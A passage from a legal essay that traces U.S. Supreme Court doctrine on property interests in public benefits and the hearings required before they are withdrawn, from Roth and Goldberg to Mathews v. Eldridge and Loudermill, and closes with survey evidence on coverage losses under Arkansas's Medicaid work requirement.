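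Stewart wrote that a benefit does not become someone's property just because he needs it or has "a unilateral expectation" of getting it. He must be able to show "a legitimate claim of entitlement". Such claims come from "existing rules or understandings that stem from an independent source such as state law", not from the Constitution. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* had such a claim because a statute defined who was eligible. They had not yet proved that they were eligible, but the purpose of the hearing was to let them try.

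Roth's one-year appointment shows how the test works. He had a property interest in his job until 30 June, so he could have demanded due process if the university had dismissed him in March. Neither the terms of his appointment nor any statute or university policy entitled him to the job after 30 June. He argued that the university rehired most teachers on yearly appointments, but the trial court had found no settled practice strong enough to count as a rule. In the companion case, *Perry v. Sindermann*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an unwritten understanding about tenure could sometimes create a property interest.

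A claimant with no property interest may still have lost liberty. If Wisconsin had accused Roth of dishonesty, or barred him from every state university, he would have been entitled to a hearing to clear his name. The state did neither, and he was still free to look for another job. This part of the ruling would have mattered more to Dorothy Bailey, whose dismissal for disloyalty damaged her reputation and came with a three-year bar from federal employment.

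Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Roth*, would have given every applicant for a government job a property right to it unless the government could show a reason for refusing. This is much closer to Reich, because the grantor has to explain a refusal. Marshall expected the objection that this would overload public administration, and answered that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". His answer is persuasive about giving reasons, but hearings are more burdensome, and he suggested summary procedures if too many people asked for an explanation.

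Stewart wrote that the Court had "fully and finally rejected the wooden distinction between 'rights' and 'privileges'". The new test gives different answers from the old one. John McAuliffe lost in 1892 because nobody had a constitutional right to be a policeman. Under *Roth*, a court would look instead at the Massachusetts law that let New Bedford's officers keep their posts during good behaviour. That law used almost the same wording as Wisconsin's tenure law, and it would probably have given him a property interest. He would still have lost a due process claim, because he had been given a hearing.

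### A policeman who "may be dismissed"

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bishop v. Wood* (1976) also concerned a policeman. The city of Marion, North Carolina, hired Bishop in June 1969 and made him a "permanent employee" after six months. The city manager dismissed him in March 1972 without a hearing, telling him privately that he had disobeyed orders, often missed training classes, lowered morale and behaved in ways unsuitable for an officer. Bishop and several other officers denied these charges in sworn statements, and Bishop offered as evidence that he made more arrests than anyone else on the force. Because the trial judge had ruled against him without a trial, the justices had to assume that the charges were false and that the city had dismissed him by mistake.

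Bishop's claim to property depended on one sentence in a city ordinance, under which a permanent employee whose work fell below the standard for his post, or who remained careless, inefficient or unsuited to it, "may be dismissed by the City Manager". Bishop took this to mean that the city could dismiss him only for those reasons, which would have entitled him to stay as long as he did his job. But the sentence does not contain the word "only". It could also be read as setting out the procedure for dismissal, while leaving the city manager free to dismiss people for other reasons or for none.

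Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a five-to-four majority, conceded that Bishop's reading of the ordinance was fair. But no North Carolina court had interpreted the ordinance, and the federal trial judge, who had practised law in the state for many years, had concluded that Bishop held his job "at the will and pleasure of the city". Stevens thought the judge's reading tenable and accepted it, so Bishop had no property interest in his job. He added that individual mistakes are inevitable in public administration, and that the Due Process Clause "is not a guarantee against incorrect or ill-advised personnel decisions".

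Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought the ordinance plainly required cause for dismissal. He suspected that the majority had found no entitlement merely because the ordinance provided no hearing. Three justices had defended such reasoning in *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), writing that an employee whose job security comes with a weak procedure "must take the bitter with the sweet". The other six rejected it because they thought that a legislature need not promise anyone a job, but once it has, the Constitution determines what procedure must come before dismissal. The Court firmly adopted the six justices' position in 1985. That position still doesn't help an employee in Bishop's situation if a court reads the rule as giving him no entitlement.

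In a separate dissent, Brennan argued that until a state's law clearly ruled out an entitlement, courts should ask whether an employee could reasonably believe that he could rely on keeping his job. Marion's six-month probation period seemed to serve little purpose if the city could dismiss permanent employees just as freely. Bishop was also the only person dismissed from the 17-person department in more than three years. Brennan accused the majority of reviving the "discredited rights/privileges distinction", since a state could now avoid due process by declaring that a benefit was not property.

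Brennan's approach fits Stewart's own statement in *Roth* that property exists to protect claims on which people rely in their daily lives. Its drawback is that it could bind a grantor to expectations the grantor never meant to create. But the city wrote the ordinance and could have made it clear, so there is a good case for making the city bear the risk of the ambiguity instead of Bishop, on whom the majority placed it.

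### When "shall" is not enough

Bishop's ordinance used the word "may". Jessica Gonzales of Castle Rock, Colorado, had a court order against her estranged husband Simon. The notice to police printed on it stated instead that officers "shall arrest" him, or seek a warrant, if they had probable cause to believe he had broken the order's terms.

One evening in June 1999, Gonzales's husband took their three daughters in violation of the order. Gonzales called the police several times and told them that he had the girls at an amusement park. They told her to wait until ten o'clock, and then until midnight. At 12.50 she went to the police station. Some hours later her husband arrived there and opened fire. The police killed him and found that he had murdered the girls, whose bodies were in his truck.

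In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that Jessica Gonzales had no property interest in having the police enforce her restraining order. A benefit is not an entitlement if officials have discretion to grant or deny it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, read the words "shall arrest" in Colorado's statute against a long tradition of police discretion in enforcing laws that sound mandatory. He required a stronger sign that Colorado had meant to end that discretion. Even if the police had a duty to arrest, he wrote, they would not necessarily have owed it to Gonzales, because criminal law ordinarily serves the public as a whole. The two dissenters answered that Colorado had passed its law because the police so often failed to act on domestic violence.

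Another article from the Cato Institute attacked the decision by comparing the police to a private security firm. If a firm had contracted to enforce the order and then behaved as the police did, the article argued, nobody would doubt that it was liable. The comparison fairly shows how little the public promise was worth. But a contract also identifies the customer to whom the firm owes the service, and Scalia thought the public promise lacked this. His opinion left Colorado free to make its police liable under state law.

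*Castle Rock* makes the test harder to pass. A holder has to show that the rule gives officials a duty to her and no real choice about carrying it out. A welfare statute usually does both, since it names the payment, the people who qualify and the agency that must pay.

### Half of Reich's security

Because entitlements come from existing rules, the body that writes the rules largely decides whether a holder has property. In *Right–Privilege Distinction*, Mahoney and Karst objected to the Court's deference to state law on this point. They concluded that Holmes's distinction, once abandoned, "has been welcomed home in new clothes".

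Under the old doctrine, a judge could decide that a public job was not property without reading the terms on which the employee held it, as Prettyman did in Bailey's case. Since *Roth*, a grantor can bind itself by what it promises, and its officials must then follow a fair procedure before they take the benefit away. This protects the holder against a careless or hostile caseworker. But *Roth* does not stop the grantor from avoiding the obligation by promising less. Stevens pointed out in *Bishop* that Marion's city council could change the ordinance, whichever reading of it was correct.

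Reich wanted holders to be secure against the grantor as well as its officials, but the Court protected them only against the officials. Nestor's case shows the difference, because the harm came from a new rule that Congress had made and no official had misapplied the rules to him. In a 1990 essay that Resnik quotes, Reich argued that due process must mean that "no person can be denied the means to economic survival". The Court has never accepted that. Resnik adds that the Court also became stricter in applying its own test, and in later cases sometimes found nothing to protect even where a statute or regulation appeared to confer a benefit.

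A reasonable defence of the Court's half is the older argument that elected officials, not judges, should control public money and public jobs. Reich himself had expected legislatures to impose many of the limits he wanted. But *Roth* gives them a reason not to, because they can avoid hearings and lawsuits by keeping their promises vague. The people with the least secure benefits therefore also get the least procedural protection. When Congress replaced AFDC in 1996, it wrote into the new law that the replacement programme created no individual entitlement.

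### Two wordings of one benefit

Suppose that a city plans to pay $300 a month towards the rent of poor households. It could write the rule in either of these ways:

- A household with an income below the limit *shall receive* the grant *if* it files a report each month.
- A household with an income below the limit *may receive* the grant.

Under the first wording, a family that is below the limit and files its reports has a claim of entitlement. If an official stops the grant because he thinks a report was late, and the family insists that it was on time, the family is in the same position as the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. It has not yet shown that it met the condition, but the rule entitles it to the grant if it did, so the city must give it a fair chance to prove its case. The grant is still property despite the condition, which defines what the family is entitled to. A family that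 admits it filed no report has no claim under the rule.

Under the second wording, a low income only makes the family eligible for consideration. The city can refuse because the money has run out or because it prefers other families, and it doesn't have to give a reason. If the city pays the grant for two years and then stops, the family, like Roth, has lost something it expected to keep, but probably not property. The family could still object that the city stopped the grant because of the family's religion or something the family said, since that complaint doesn't depend on having an entitlement.

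The verb in a rule does not always determine whether someone has an entitlement. Jessica Gonzales lost despite the word "shall", and a 1926 case that the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned in a footnote to *Roth* suggests that "may" does not always defeat a claim. A certified public accountant named Goldsmith wanted to practise before the federal Board of Tax Appeals. The board's rules made qualified lawyers and certified public accountants eligible but added that the board "may in its discretion deny admission", and it turned him down without a hearing. Goldsmith lost on other grounds, but Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the eligibility rules gave him an interest that due process protected, and that the board could use its discretion only after a fair investigation and a chance for him to answer.

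Many rules fall between the two wordings. A city could write that a household shall receive the grant "if the director is satisfied with its conduct". A court might well find no entitlement in this rule, even though it sounds like a promise, because it leaves nearly everything to the director's judgment. The household's claim would be much stronger if the rule listed the kinds of conduct that would end the grant and stated that nothing else would. Similar wording in Bishop's ordinance would have avoided the argument over it.

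The looser wording also has a drawback for the city, because a family that can lose the grant at any time for no stated reason would be unwise to rely on it when signing a year's lease. If the grant is meant to let poor households settle somewhere, the city has a good reason to use the first wording and accept the hearings that come with it.

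## What hearing must come before withdrawal?

The holder of an entitlement can insist on a fair procedure if the grantor wants to end it, but that doesn't settle how much procedure is required or whether it must come before the benefit stops. For someone who lives on the benefit, the timing may matter more than the quality of the hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City and its welfare recipients disagreed mainly about timing.

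### New York's review on paper

When the recipients sued, the city could cut off aid without any prior notice or hearing. New state rules then gave local agencies two options. One let the recipient appear before the official reviewing the case and give evidence. The city chose the other, under which that official saw only the file. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss it with the recipient before recommending termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, he sent the recipient a letter with the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask for review by a more senior official, and could send in a written statement. If that official also found the recipient ineligible, the city stopped the aid immediately.

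A fuller hearing came afterwards, before an independent state officer. The recipient could appear in person and cross-examine witnesses, and if he won, he received everything the city had wrongly withheld. State rules required this hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded in the U.S. Supreme Court that officials did not meet these deadlines.

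The city argued that the paper review and the later hearing were enough together. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, disagreed. A dismissed employee or a blacklisted contractor also loses something valuable, but an eligible welfare recipient whose aid stops before the hearing may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Brennan added that someone who has to find food each day is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy.

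The city also argued that stopping payments first saved money on both benefits and hearings, because most people accepted termination without a challenge. Brennan accepted that prior hearings would cost more, and that the city would probably never recover what it paid ineligible people before their hearings. But he thought prompt hearings would keep the expense down, and that the state had its own interest in not cutting off people who qualified.

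### What the city had to add

Brennan found no fault with the content of New York's notice, and would not say that seven days' notice was always too short. The procedure failed because recipients could not appear before the official who made the decision. They had to be able to put their case to that official orally, and to confront and cross-examine the witnesses against them. The loyalty boards had not let Dorothy Bailey confront or cross-examine her accusers.

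Brennan thought written statements were not a realistic substitute for speaking in person. Most recipients could not write effectively or pay someone to do it for them, and a letter cannot respond to the points that seem to trouble the official. The caseworker, who had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient, could not speak for him either.

The recipient could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to provide one. The official had to base his decision only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, give his reasons, and identify the evidence he relied on. He also had to be impartial; some earlier involvement in the case did not disqualify him, but he could not review a decision he had helped to make.

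This is much less than a trial. Officials did not have to follow a set order of proof, keep a complete record or write a full opinion, since the state hearing would come later. A state that wanted only one hearing could keep paying until it had held the full one. Brennan also left open whether written argument might be enough when nobody disputes the facts. Barbara James was in roughly that position a year later, since she admitted refusing the caseworker's visit.

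On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Wheeler v. Montgomery* (1970) that California's three days' notice and informal meeting with the caseworker were not enough without a chance to give oral evidence and cross-examine witnesses.

### The dissents in *Goldberg*

The vote was five to three. Justice Hugo Black, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart dissented, although Stewart found the question close. Some reprints of the opinion mistakenly add Justice Harry Blackmun to the majority. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Justices of the Supreme Court During the Time of These Reports* records that he took his seat on 9 June 1970, eleven weeks after the decision.

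Black's legal objection was that the majority had weighed the recipient's need against the government's costs, decided what would be fair, and called the result constitutional law. He wrote that judges had no guidance for this in the text of the Constitution, so nobody could predict how they would weigh these interests next time.

Black also compared the city to a debtor. Someone who makes regular payments and comes to believe that he owes nothing ordinarily stops paying, and the other side has to sue. Black knew of no other rule that made such a person keep paying a claimant too poor ever to return the money. The comparison is accurate about the money, but someone has to bear the risk of a mistake while the dispute lasts. The majority moved that risk from the recipient, where Black would have left it, to the city, because a city can survive months of mistaken payments more easily than a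 destitute family can survive months without any.

Black predicted that the majority's reasoning would lead the Court to require payments until all appeals were finished, because a recipient who cannot survive the wait for a hearing cannot survive the wait for an appeal either. He expected the Court to require free lawyers as well. He also predicted that a government unable to stop payments for years would investigate applicants exhaustively before admitting anyone, so needy people would wait longer for their first cheque. The Court disproved the first prediction within six years by declining to extend *Goldberg* to disability benefits. Whether the second is right depends on how agencies behave.

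Burger thought the Court should have waited. Federal rules due to take effect that July would have continued AFDC payments until after a hearing and supplied a lawyer, which was more than Brennan required. But those rules would not have covered six of the twenty plaintiffs, who received Home Relief, a programme New York ran without federal money. Burger also asked whether the ruling covered reductions in aid and first applications. Two months later the Court sent a case about reductions back to a trial court to reconsider in light of *Goldberg*, and the same three justices dissented, as FindLaw reports.

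### Parole as liberty on conditions

Parole is the closest human parallel to a conditional AI entitlement, because a parolee leaves prison before his sentence ends and stays out only while he obeys certain rules.

In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what a state must do before sending a parolee back to prison. Chief Justice Burger wrote in the opinion that parolees often needed their parole officer's permission to change jobs, move house, marry, drive or travel. Some rules were very vague, such as a ban on "undesirable" associations. By one estimate, 35 to 45 per cent of parolees had their parole revoked and went back to prison.

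Morrissey had pleaded guilty in Iowa to passing false cheques and received a sentence of up to seven years. The state paroled him in June 1968. Seven months later his parole officer had him arrested and held in the county jail. The officer reported that Morrissey had bought a car and obtained credit under an assumed name, driven without permission, given the police false details after a minor accident, and failed to report where he was living. A week after the arrest, the parole board read this report and revoked his parole.

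The second parolee, Booher, had a similar case. He had left his permitted area, was out of work, and had told his officer that he would not take a job paying $2.25 to $2.75 an hour. Both men said they had received no hearing.

Iowa law allowed the state to return a parolee to prison "at any time". A federal appeals court ruled for the state by four votes to three. The court accepted that calling parole a privilege no longer settled the question. But it reasoned that a parolee was still in custody, and that trial-like hearings might make the board reluctant to grant parole.

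Burger and Stewart had both dissented in *Goldberg*, but in *Morrissey* all nine justices agreed that a parolee was owed a hearing. Burger wrote that it was "hardly useful any longer" to ask whether a parolee's liberty was a right or a privilege. He pointed out that a parolee could hold a job, live with his family and form lasting ties, sometimes for years. In one case that Burger cited, a state had revoked a man's parole after eight years, with fifteen still to run. He concluded that this liberty was valuable "by whatever name" and that the Fourteenth Amendment protected it.

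Burger also wrote that the parolee had relied on "at least an implicit promise" that he would stay free as long as he kept the conditions. Burger found this promise in the way parole worked, although the words "at any time" in Iowa's statute seem to promise nothing. The state released people on stated conditions, and parole operated on the assumption that anyone who substantially kept them would stay free. Similar statutory wording could easily have defeated a claim to a job or a payment, but Burger was dealing with physical freedom, which the Due Process Clause protects by name. *Morrissey* is therefore good support for a holder who relies on an implied promise to keep his liberty, but much weaker support for one who relies on such a promise to keep a payment.

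### Two questions and two hearings

Burger divided the decision to revoke parole into two questions. The first is whether the parolee broke a condition, which is a matter of past fact. The second is whether to send him back to prison or take some milder step, which requires the board to predict how he will behave if he stays out.

Iowa argued that revocation was too discretionary for hearings to be workable. Burger replied that the board must establish a violation before it exercises any discretion, and that it then needs to know how many violations there were and how serious they were. A parolee who admits a violation can therefore still use a hearing to argue that it does not justify prison.

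Burger gave the state's interests considerable weight. The state had already convicted the parolee and needed to be able to return him to prison without another criminal trial. But it gained nothing from acting on false information, and fair treatment would make a parolee more likely to reform. Burger dismissed the fear that boards would grant parole less often, citing a study that found no decrease in Michigan, where parolees had extensive rights. Two years earlier, he had largely agreed with Black's similar warning about welfare. The cases differ, though, because prison costs far more than parole, so a state that responded to hearings by refusing parole would spend more money.

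A state must now hold two hearings. The first takes place soon after the arrest and near the scene of the alleged violation, while witnesses are available and the information is fresh. The only issue is whether there is reasonable ground to believe that the parolee broke a condition. Someone not directly involved in the case, who can be another parole officer, must conduct the hearing. The state must tell the parolee the allegations. He can speak, bring documents and witnesses, and question people who informed against him, unless that would endanger them. If the hearing officer finds reasonable ground, the state can detain the parolee until the board decides.

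The second hearing must come within a reasonable time, and Burger thought two months acceptable. It settles the disputed facts and whether they justify revocation. He listed six minimum requirements:

1. written notice of the alleged violations;
2. disclosure of the evidence against the parolee;
3. a chance to appear in person and present witnesses and documents;
4. a right to confront and cross-examine hostile witnesses, unless the hearing officer finds good cause to refuse;
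5. a "neutral and detached" body, such as a parole board, whose members need not be judges or lawyers;
6. a written statement of the evidence relied on and the reasons for revoking parole.

The list closely resembles Brennan's in *Goldberg*, but the timing is worse for the parolee, who could be in jail throughout the process, while a welfare recipient kept his payments until the city had heard him. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in part, would have let a parolee remain free until the board had acted, unless he was accused of a new crime. Burger's rule protects the public against dangerous parolees, but it also means jailing some people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. Burger also declined to decide whether a parolee could have a lawyer. Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, replied that *Goldberg* plainly allowed a parolee to bring one.

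It is unclear whether the ruling helped Morrissey himself. Iowa's lawyers told the justices, for the first time in the case, that the board had heard both men after their return to prison and that both had confessed. The lawyers relied on interviews with two board members, one of whom recalled that only three returned parolees in recent years had not admitted the charges, and that neither man was among them. The men's lawyers answered that the board had reversed only one of its 540 most recent revocations after a hearing, which suggested that the hearings were not a serious check. The justices sent the case back for findings. If the men had admitted violations that were reasonable grounds for revocation under Iowa's own standards, that would end the matter.

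### Disability benefits and the three factors

*Goldberg* and *Morrissey* each decided what hearing was required for one kind of loss. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out a general method for deciding what hearing is required. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a strained back, and doctors later found that he had diabetes. In March 1972 he reported in a questionnaire that he was no better. The state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled, giving its reasons and inviting him to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency did not change its view, and his benefits ended after July.

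Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider, and then gone to a full hearing, with back pay if he won. Instead he sued for a hearing before the payments stopped. He won in the lower courts and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to two, with Justice John Paul Stevens taking no part. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, told courts to consider three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
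- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of any extra safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra safeguard would require.

On the first factor, Powell wrote that Eldridge's need was probably less than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. A disabled worker may have savings, a working spouse or a private pension, and can apply for other aid. But Powell conceded that the hardship could be significant, since a worker wrongly cut off had little prospect of finding work and would wait more than a year for a hearing and decision.

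Brennan, dissenting with Marshall, called the majority's view of the harm speculative. Eldridge's side said the family had already lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Powell's method gives such facts little weight because it bases the procedure on "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency needs a standard procedure, but Eldridge's family suffered the harm Powell thought most disabled workers would avoid.

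The case differed from *Goldberg* mainly on the second factor. Welfare disputes often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, while disability decisions usually depended on doctors' reports, X-rays and test results, which an official can judge on paper. The agency also told the recipient its tentative view and let his representative see the whole file before the payments stopped, so he could answer the points that mattered.

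Eldridge's supporters argued that the agency made too many mistakes for this to be adequate. They pointed out that recipients who appealed a reconsideration decision won 58.6 per cent of the time. Powell thought this figure overstated the problem, because it counted only people who had appealed. As a share of all denials, reversals came to 12.2 per cent. About three-quarters of these reversals happened at reconsideration, which typically took two months, and without them the rate fell to 3.3 per cent. Powell also warned that a reversal did not always mean the agency had made a mistake earlier, because recipients could add new evidence at any stage. In 30 to 40 per cent of the appealed cases, there was a fresh medical examination.

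People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 58.6 per cent rate is a poor guide to the typical termination. But the lower rates count every unappealed decision as correct, and Eldridge himself had not appealed within the agency. Even at 3.3 per cent, roughly one person in thirty won only at the slower stages, after living without the money. Powell called the statistics relevant but not controlling.

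On the third factor, he counted the cost of both the extra hearings and the payments that would continue until they took place. He expected most recipients to ask for a hearing if doing so kept their payments going. Because a welfare programme has limited funds, the cost might then "come out of the pockets of the deserving". He also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the procedure. This deference is harder to accept, since those officials have to pay for any safeguard they add.

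### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose an agency ends 1,000 people's benefits in a year, and 100 of those decisions are wrong. Giving everyone a prior hearing would cost $200 per person, or $200,000 in total, and would prevent 60 of the 100 mistakes.

The hearings break even if each mistake does about $3,333 of harm. At $3,000 per mistake, they prevent $180,000 of harm, which is less than they cost. At $10,000 per mistake, they prevent $600,000 of harm and are clearly worthwhile.

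The answer also depends on what counts as a cost. Suppose the agency has to pay everyone $300 more while they wait for a hearing. The 900 people who were rightly losing their benefits then receive $270,000 that the agency will probably never recover, and the total cost rises to $470,000. Each mistake would have to do more than about $7,800 of harm to justify the hearings. The cost would fall if only people who objected received a hearing and most people accepted the decision.

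Courts do not do this calculation in dollars. In Eldridge's case the two sides gave widely varying estimates of the cost, and Powell said only that it "would not be insubstantial". He also wrote that financial cost alone could not decide the question. The calculation is still useful because it shows where the justices disagreed. Powell and Brennan could have accepted the same error rate and still reached opposite results, because they had very different views of how much a year without benefits harms a disabled worker's family.

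The calculation leaves out any value in hearing people whose benefits the agency is right to end. Burger gave that value some weight in *Morrissey*, where he thought a parolee would respond better to a decision that did not seem arbitrary.

### The bitter with the sweet

The three factors matter only if courts decide what procedure is due. But existing rules determine whether a holder has an entitlement, so a grantor might reasonably ask why the same rules can't also set the procedure for withdrawing it. This question came up in *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), two years before Eldridge's case.

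Wayne Kennedy worked for a federal anti-poverty agency in Chicago. His superiors charged him with recklessly and publicly accusing the regional director, Wendell Verduin, and Verduin's assistant of attempted bribery. Kennedy had allegedly said that the two had offered a community organisation's representative a $100,000 grant for signing a statement against him and a colleague. Verduin himself ruled on the charges and dismissed Kennedy. Kennedy could get a full hearing only after his dismissal, with back pay if he won.

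The federal statute allowed dismissal "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". The same section gave employees written notice and time to reply, but stated that a hearing was not required. Justice William Rehnquist, in a U.S. Supreme Court opinion that two other justices joined, wrote that Kennedy had to take the bitter with the sweet, and could not claim the job protection without accepting the limited procedure that came with it. Federal employees had once held their jobs entirely at their superiors' pleasure. Congress had chosen to give them some security, but had limited the procedure to keep the new scheme from becoming too burdensome. Kennedy was therefore protected only against dismissal without cause as determined by that procedure.

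This is the greater-includes-the-lesser argument applied to procedure. Congress could have given Kennedy no job security, so it could give him job security with only a weak hearing. Rehnquist added that courts had sometimes refused to let people claim a benefit under a statute while attacking its conditions, though he admitted that they applied this rule unevenly. His position is persuasive as a reading of what Congress meant to grant.

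Rehnquist's argument would leave the Due Process Clause with almost no effect. A statute could promise a benefit to everyone who qualified but let officials end it on the basis of an anonymous letter, and that procedure would be constitutional simply because the statute specified it. The other six justices in *Arnett v. Kennedy* rejected Rehnquist's view, but Kennedy still lost. According to Karst, three of those six did not think due process entitled him to a full hearing before dismissal. Powell, for example, thought that notice, a chance to reply and a later hearing reasonably balanced Kennedy's interests against the government's need to remove employees who obstructed its work.

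Because the justices were so divided, Rehnquist's argument remained available until the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill was a school security guard in Ohio, where the law protected employees like him from dismissal without cause. The school board dismissed him without first letting him respond, because he had not disclosed a felony conviction on his job application. He said he had thought the conviction was for a lesser offence.

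The Court sided with the six justices who had rejected the argument in *Arnett*, and only Rehnquist held to his earlier view. Even so, before dismissing Loudermill, the board only had to tell him the charge, explain its evidence and let him give his side. It could hold the full hearing afterwards.

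## How hearings and compliance conditions work in practice

A right to answer is most useful to people like James Loudermill, who knew what the school board had accused him of, disputed it, and went to court. Whether hearings protect entitlement holders more generally depends on how many ask for one and whether a hearing officer can correct the mistakes that cause people to lose their benefits.

A grantor that enforces a condition can wrongly remove someone who complied or keep someone who did not. Hearings check only for wrongful removal, because people request them to avoid losing a benefit. Hearing statistics therefore provide almost no information about wrongful retention, and they include wrongful removals only when people contest them.

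### Who asks for a hearing, and who wins

The disability figures in George Eldridge's case suggest roughly how few people reach a hearing. If the 58.6 per cent success rate on appeal and the 3.3 per cent rate of late reversals cover the same cases, only about 6 per cent of the people denied benefits in the early 1970s took their case beyond reconsideration. Some of the others had already won at that stage, and many were no longer disabled. The figures do not show how many were still disabled but gave up.

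Brennan's point about destitute recipients suggests that a low rate of appeals could mean either that officials seldom make mistakes or that the people they harm are too poor, ill or confused to object.

Prison discipline avoids part of this problem because a charge normally leads to a hearing without the prisoner having to start an appeal. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a state could not take away a prisoner's credits towards early release without a fair procedure, and such hearings became routine. Resnik reports that in 2018 Oregon held about 14,000 people in prison and conducted more than 10,000 disciplinary hearings. Hearing officers dismissed about 13 per cent of the cases. This suggests that the hearings were more than a formality, but it doesn't show how many of the dismissed charges were true or how many of the others were false.

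Welfare hearings also vary with the judge who presides. Nearly all states kept their hearing systems after Congress replaced AFDC in 1996. *Revisiting the Promise of Kelly v. Goldberg* used focused ethnography, a method based on close observation of one setting, to study these hearings and found that the system "works unevenly". Some administrative law judges behaved as "super bureaucrats" and shared the welfare agency's concern with procedural compliance. A recipient who is plainly poor but has missed a form can expect little help from such a judge. Focused ethnography does not measure how often hearings go wrong in this way.

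### Super's critique and the case for deterrence

Reich once visited Resnik's class while her students were discussing Eldridge's case. When she asked him to comment, he first said only "security". He thought the Court had weighed the government's costs but placed no value on people's need to feel safe. Resnik also cites a 1976 critique by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who objected that Powell's three factors left out the government's duties to treat like cases alike and to get benefits to the people Congress meant to have them.

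In *A New New Property* (2013), the law professor David Super argued that Reich's *The New Property* led to a revolution in procedure but did not achieve its main aim of making people who depend on government assistance as secure as landowners. He found that procedural rights had proved "largely ineffectual", especially for people on low incomes, as Reich had predicted. In the half-century after Reich wrote, inequality grew, legislatures repeatedly cut anti-poverty programmes, and the loss of power that Reich had feared for everyone fell mainly on the poor.

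Super therefore looked to other parts of property law. Among other things, he wanted courts to treat subsistence benefits as property under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. This would protect people against benefit cuts as well as careless officials, but it faces the same fiscal objection as Reich's suggestion of compensation.

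A defender of hearings could reply that Super undervalues their deterrent effect. An official who may have to produce evidence and explain a decision to an impartial person has a reason to check the file before ending anyone's payments. Hearing statistics don't count the terminations that officials decide against, so if hearings deterred nearly all wrongful terminations, hardly any appeals would succeed. NCLEJ, the legal centre that argued *Goldberg* in the Supreme Court, adds that many public programmes have built the ruling into their statutes and daily operations. Recipients may benefit from the ruling without knowing about it.

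This reply is plausible, but a low number of successful appeals can't prove it, because the number would also be low if recipients were discouraged from appealing. Deterrence also depends on an official who exercises judgment and could be more careful, so it has much less effect when the state ends a benefit because a report did not arrive.

### Arkansas as a natural experiment

The Arkansas rule, which took effect in June 2018, was the first work requirement in Medicaid. It required people aged 30 to 49 to work 80 hours a month unless they were exempt, for example because of pregnancy, disability or full-time study. Job training, community service and similar activities also counted towards the 80 hours. People had to file monthly reports online, and anyone who failed to comply or report for three months in a year lost coverage. The graduate student in Little Rock who lost his antidepressants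 may well have been exempt if he was studying full time.

By December the state had notified nearly 17,000 adults that it had removed them from Medicaid, and the total reached 18,000 before a federal judge halted the programme in March 2019. To study the effects, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed 5,955 low-income adults by telephone, about half in late 2016 and half in late 2018. Because the rule applied to one age group in one state, they could compare that group with other Arkansans and with adults in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas.

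The table gives the percentage of each group covered through Medicaid or the subsidised insurance marketplace, which Arkansas used for most of its newly eligible adults.

| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 70.5 | 63.7 | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8 | 55.7 | +3.9 |
| Other states, aged 30–49 | 59.0 | 60.4 | +1.4 |
| Other states, other ages | 46.2 | 44.9 | −1.3 |

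In Arkansas, the target group did 10.7 points worse than other ages. In the other states, people aged 30 to 49 did 2.7 points better than other ages. The difference is 13.4 points, or 13.2 after Sommers and colleagues adjusted for education, sex, race and similar characteristics. This method removes the effects of trends that affected all four states and of changes that affected Arkansans of every age.

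The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.2 to 23.3 points. About half of it comes from changes in the comparison groups, so it depends on how closely the target group would have followed them without the rule. Only 14 per cent of the people contacted completed the 2018 survey. Still, coverage clearly fell, and the share of people with no insurance rose by an estimated 7.1 points.

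Employment did not rise. The share of the target group working at least 20 hours a week fell from 42.4 to 38.9 per cent between 2017 and 2018, and the three comparison groups had similar falls. Supporters said the policy needed more time. In *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020) interviewed another 2,706 adults in late 2019, eighteen months after the rule began, and again found no increase in employment. By then most of the coverage losses had reversed after the court order.

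Employment had little room to rise because nearly 97 per cent of the target group had met the requirement before it took effect or should have been exempt. CBPP, a research organisation opposed to such rules, reports in *Medicaid Work Requirements Can't Be Fixed* that in one month only 0.5 per cent of the people subject to the requirement had newly reported work hours. Some of those people might have found jobs anyway.

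### How many of those removed had complied?

The researchers had no enrolment records to match with people's answers in either survey, so they could not count how many of the 18,000 had been working or exempt and could only compare totals. In 2018, 3.9 per cent of the target group neither met the requirement nor qualified for an exemption. Even if all of them had been enrolled and lost coverage, they would account for less than a third of the 13.2-point fall. The rest would have to be people who had met the requirement or should have been exempt.

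This is good evidence that Arkansas removed many people it should have kept, but it doesn't give an exact share. At the low end of the confidence interval, 3.2 points, people who had not complied could account for the whole fall. People may also have exaggerated how much they worked. CBPP found that far more Arkansans were losing coverage than were presumed to be neither working nor exempt, which supports the larger estimate.

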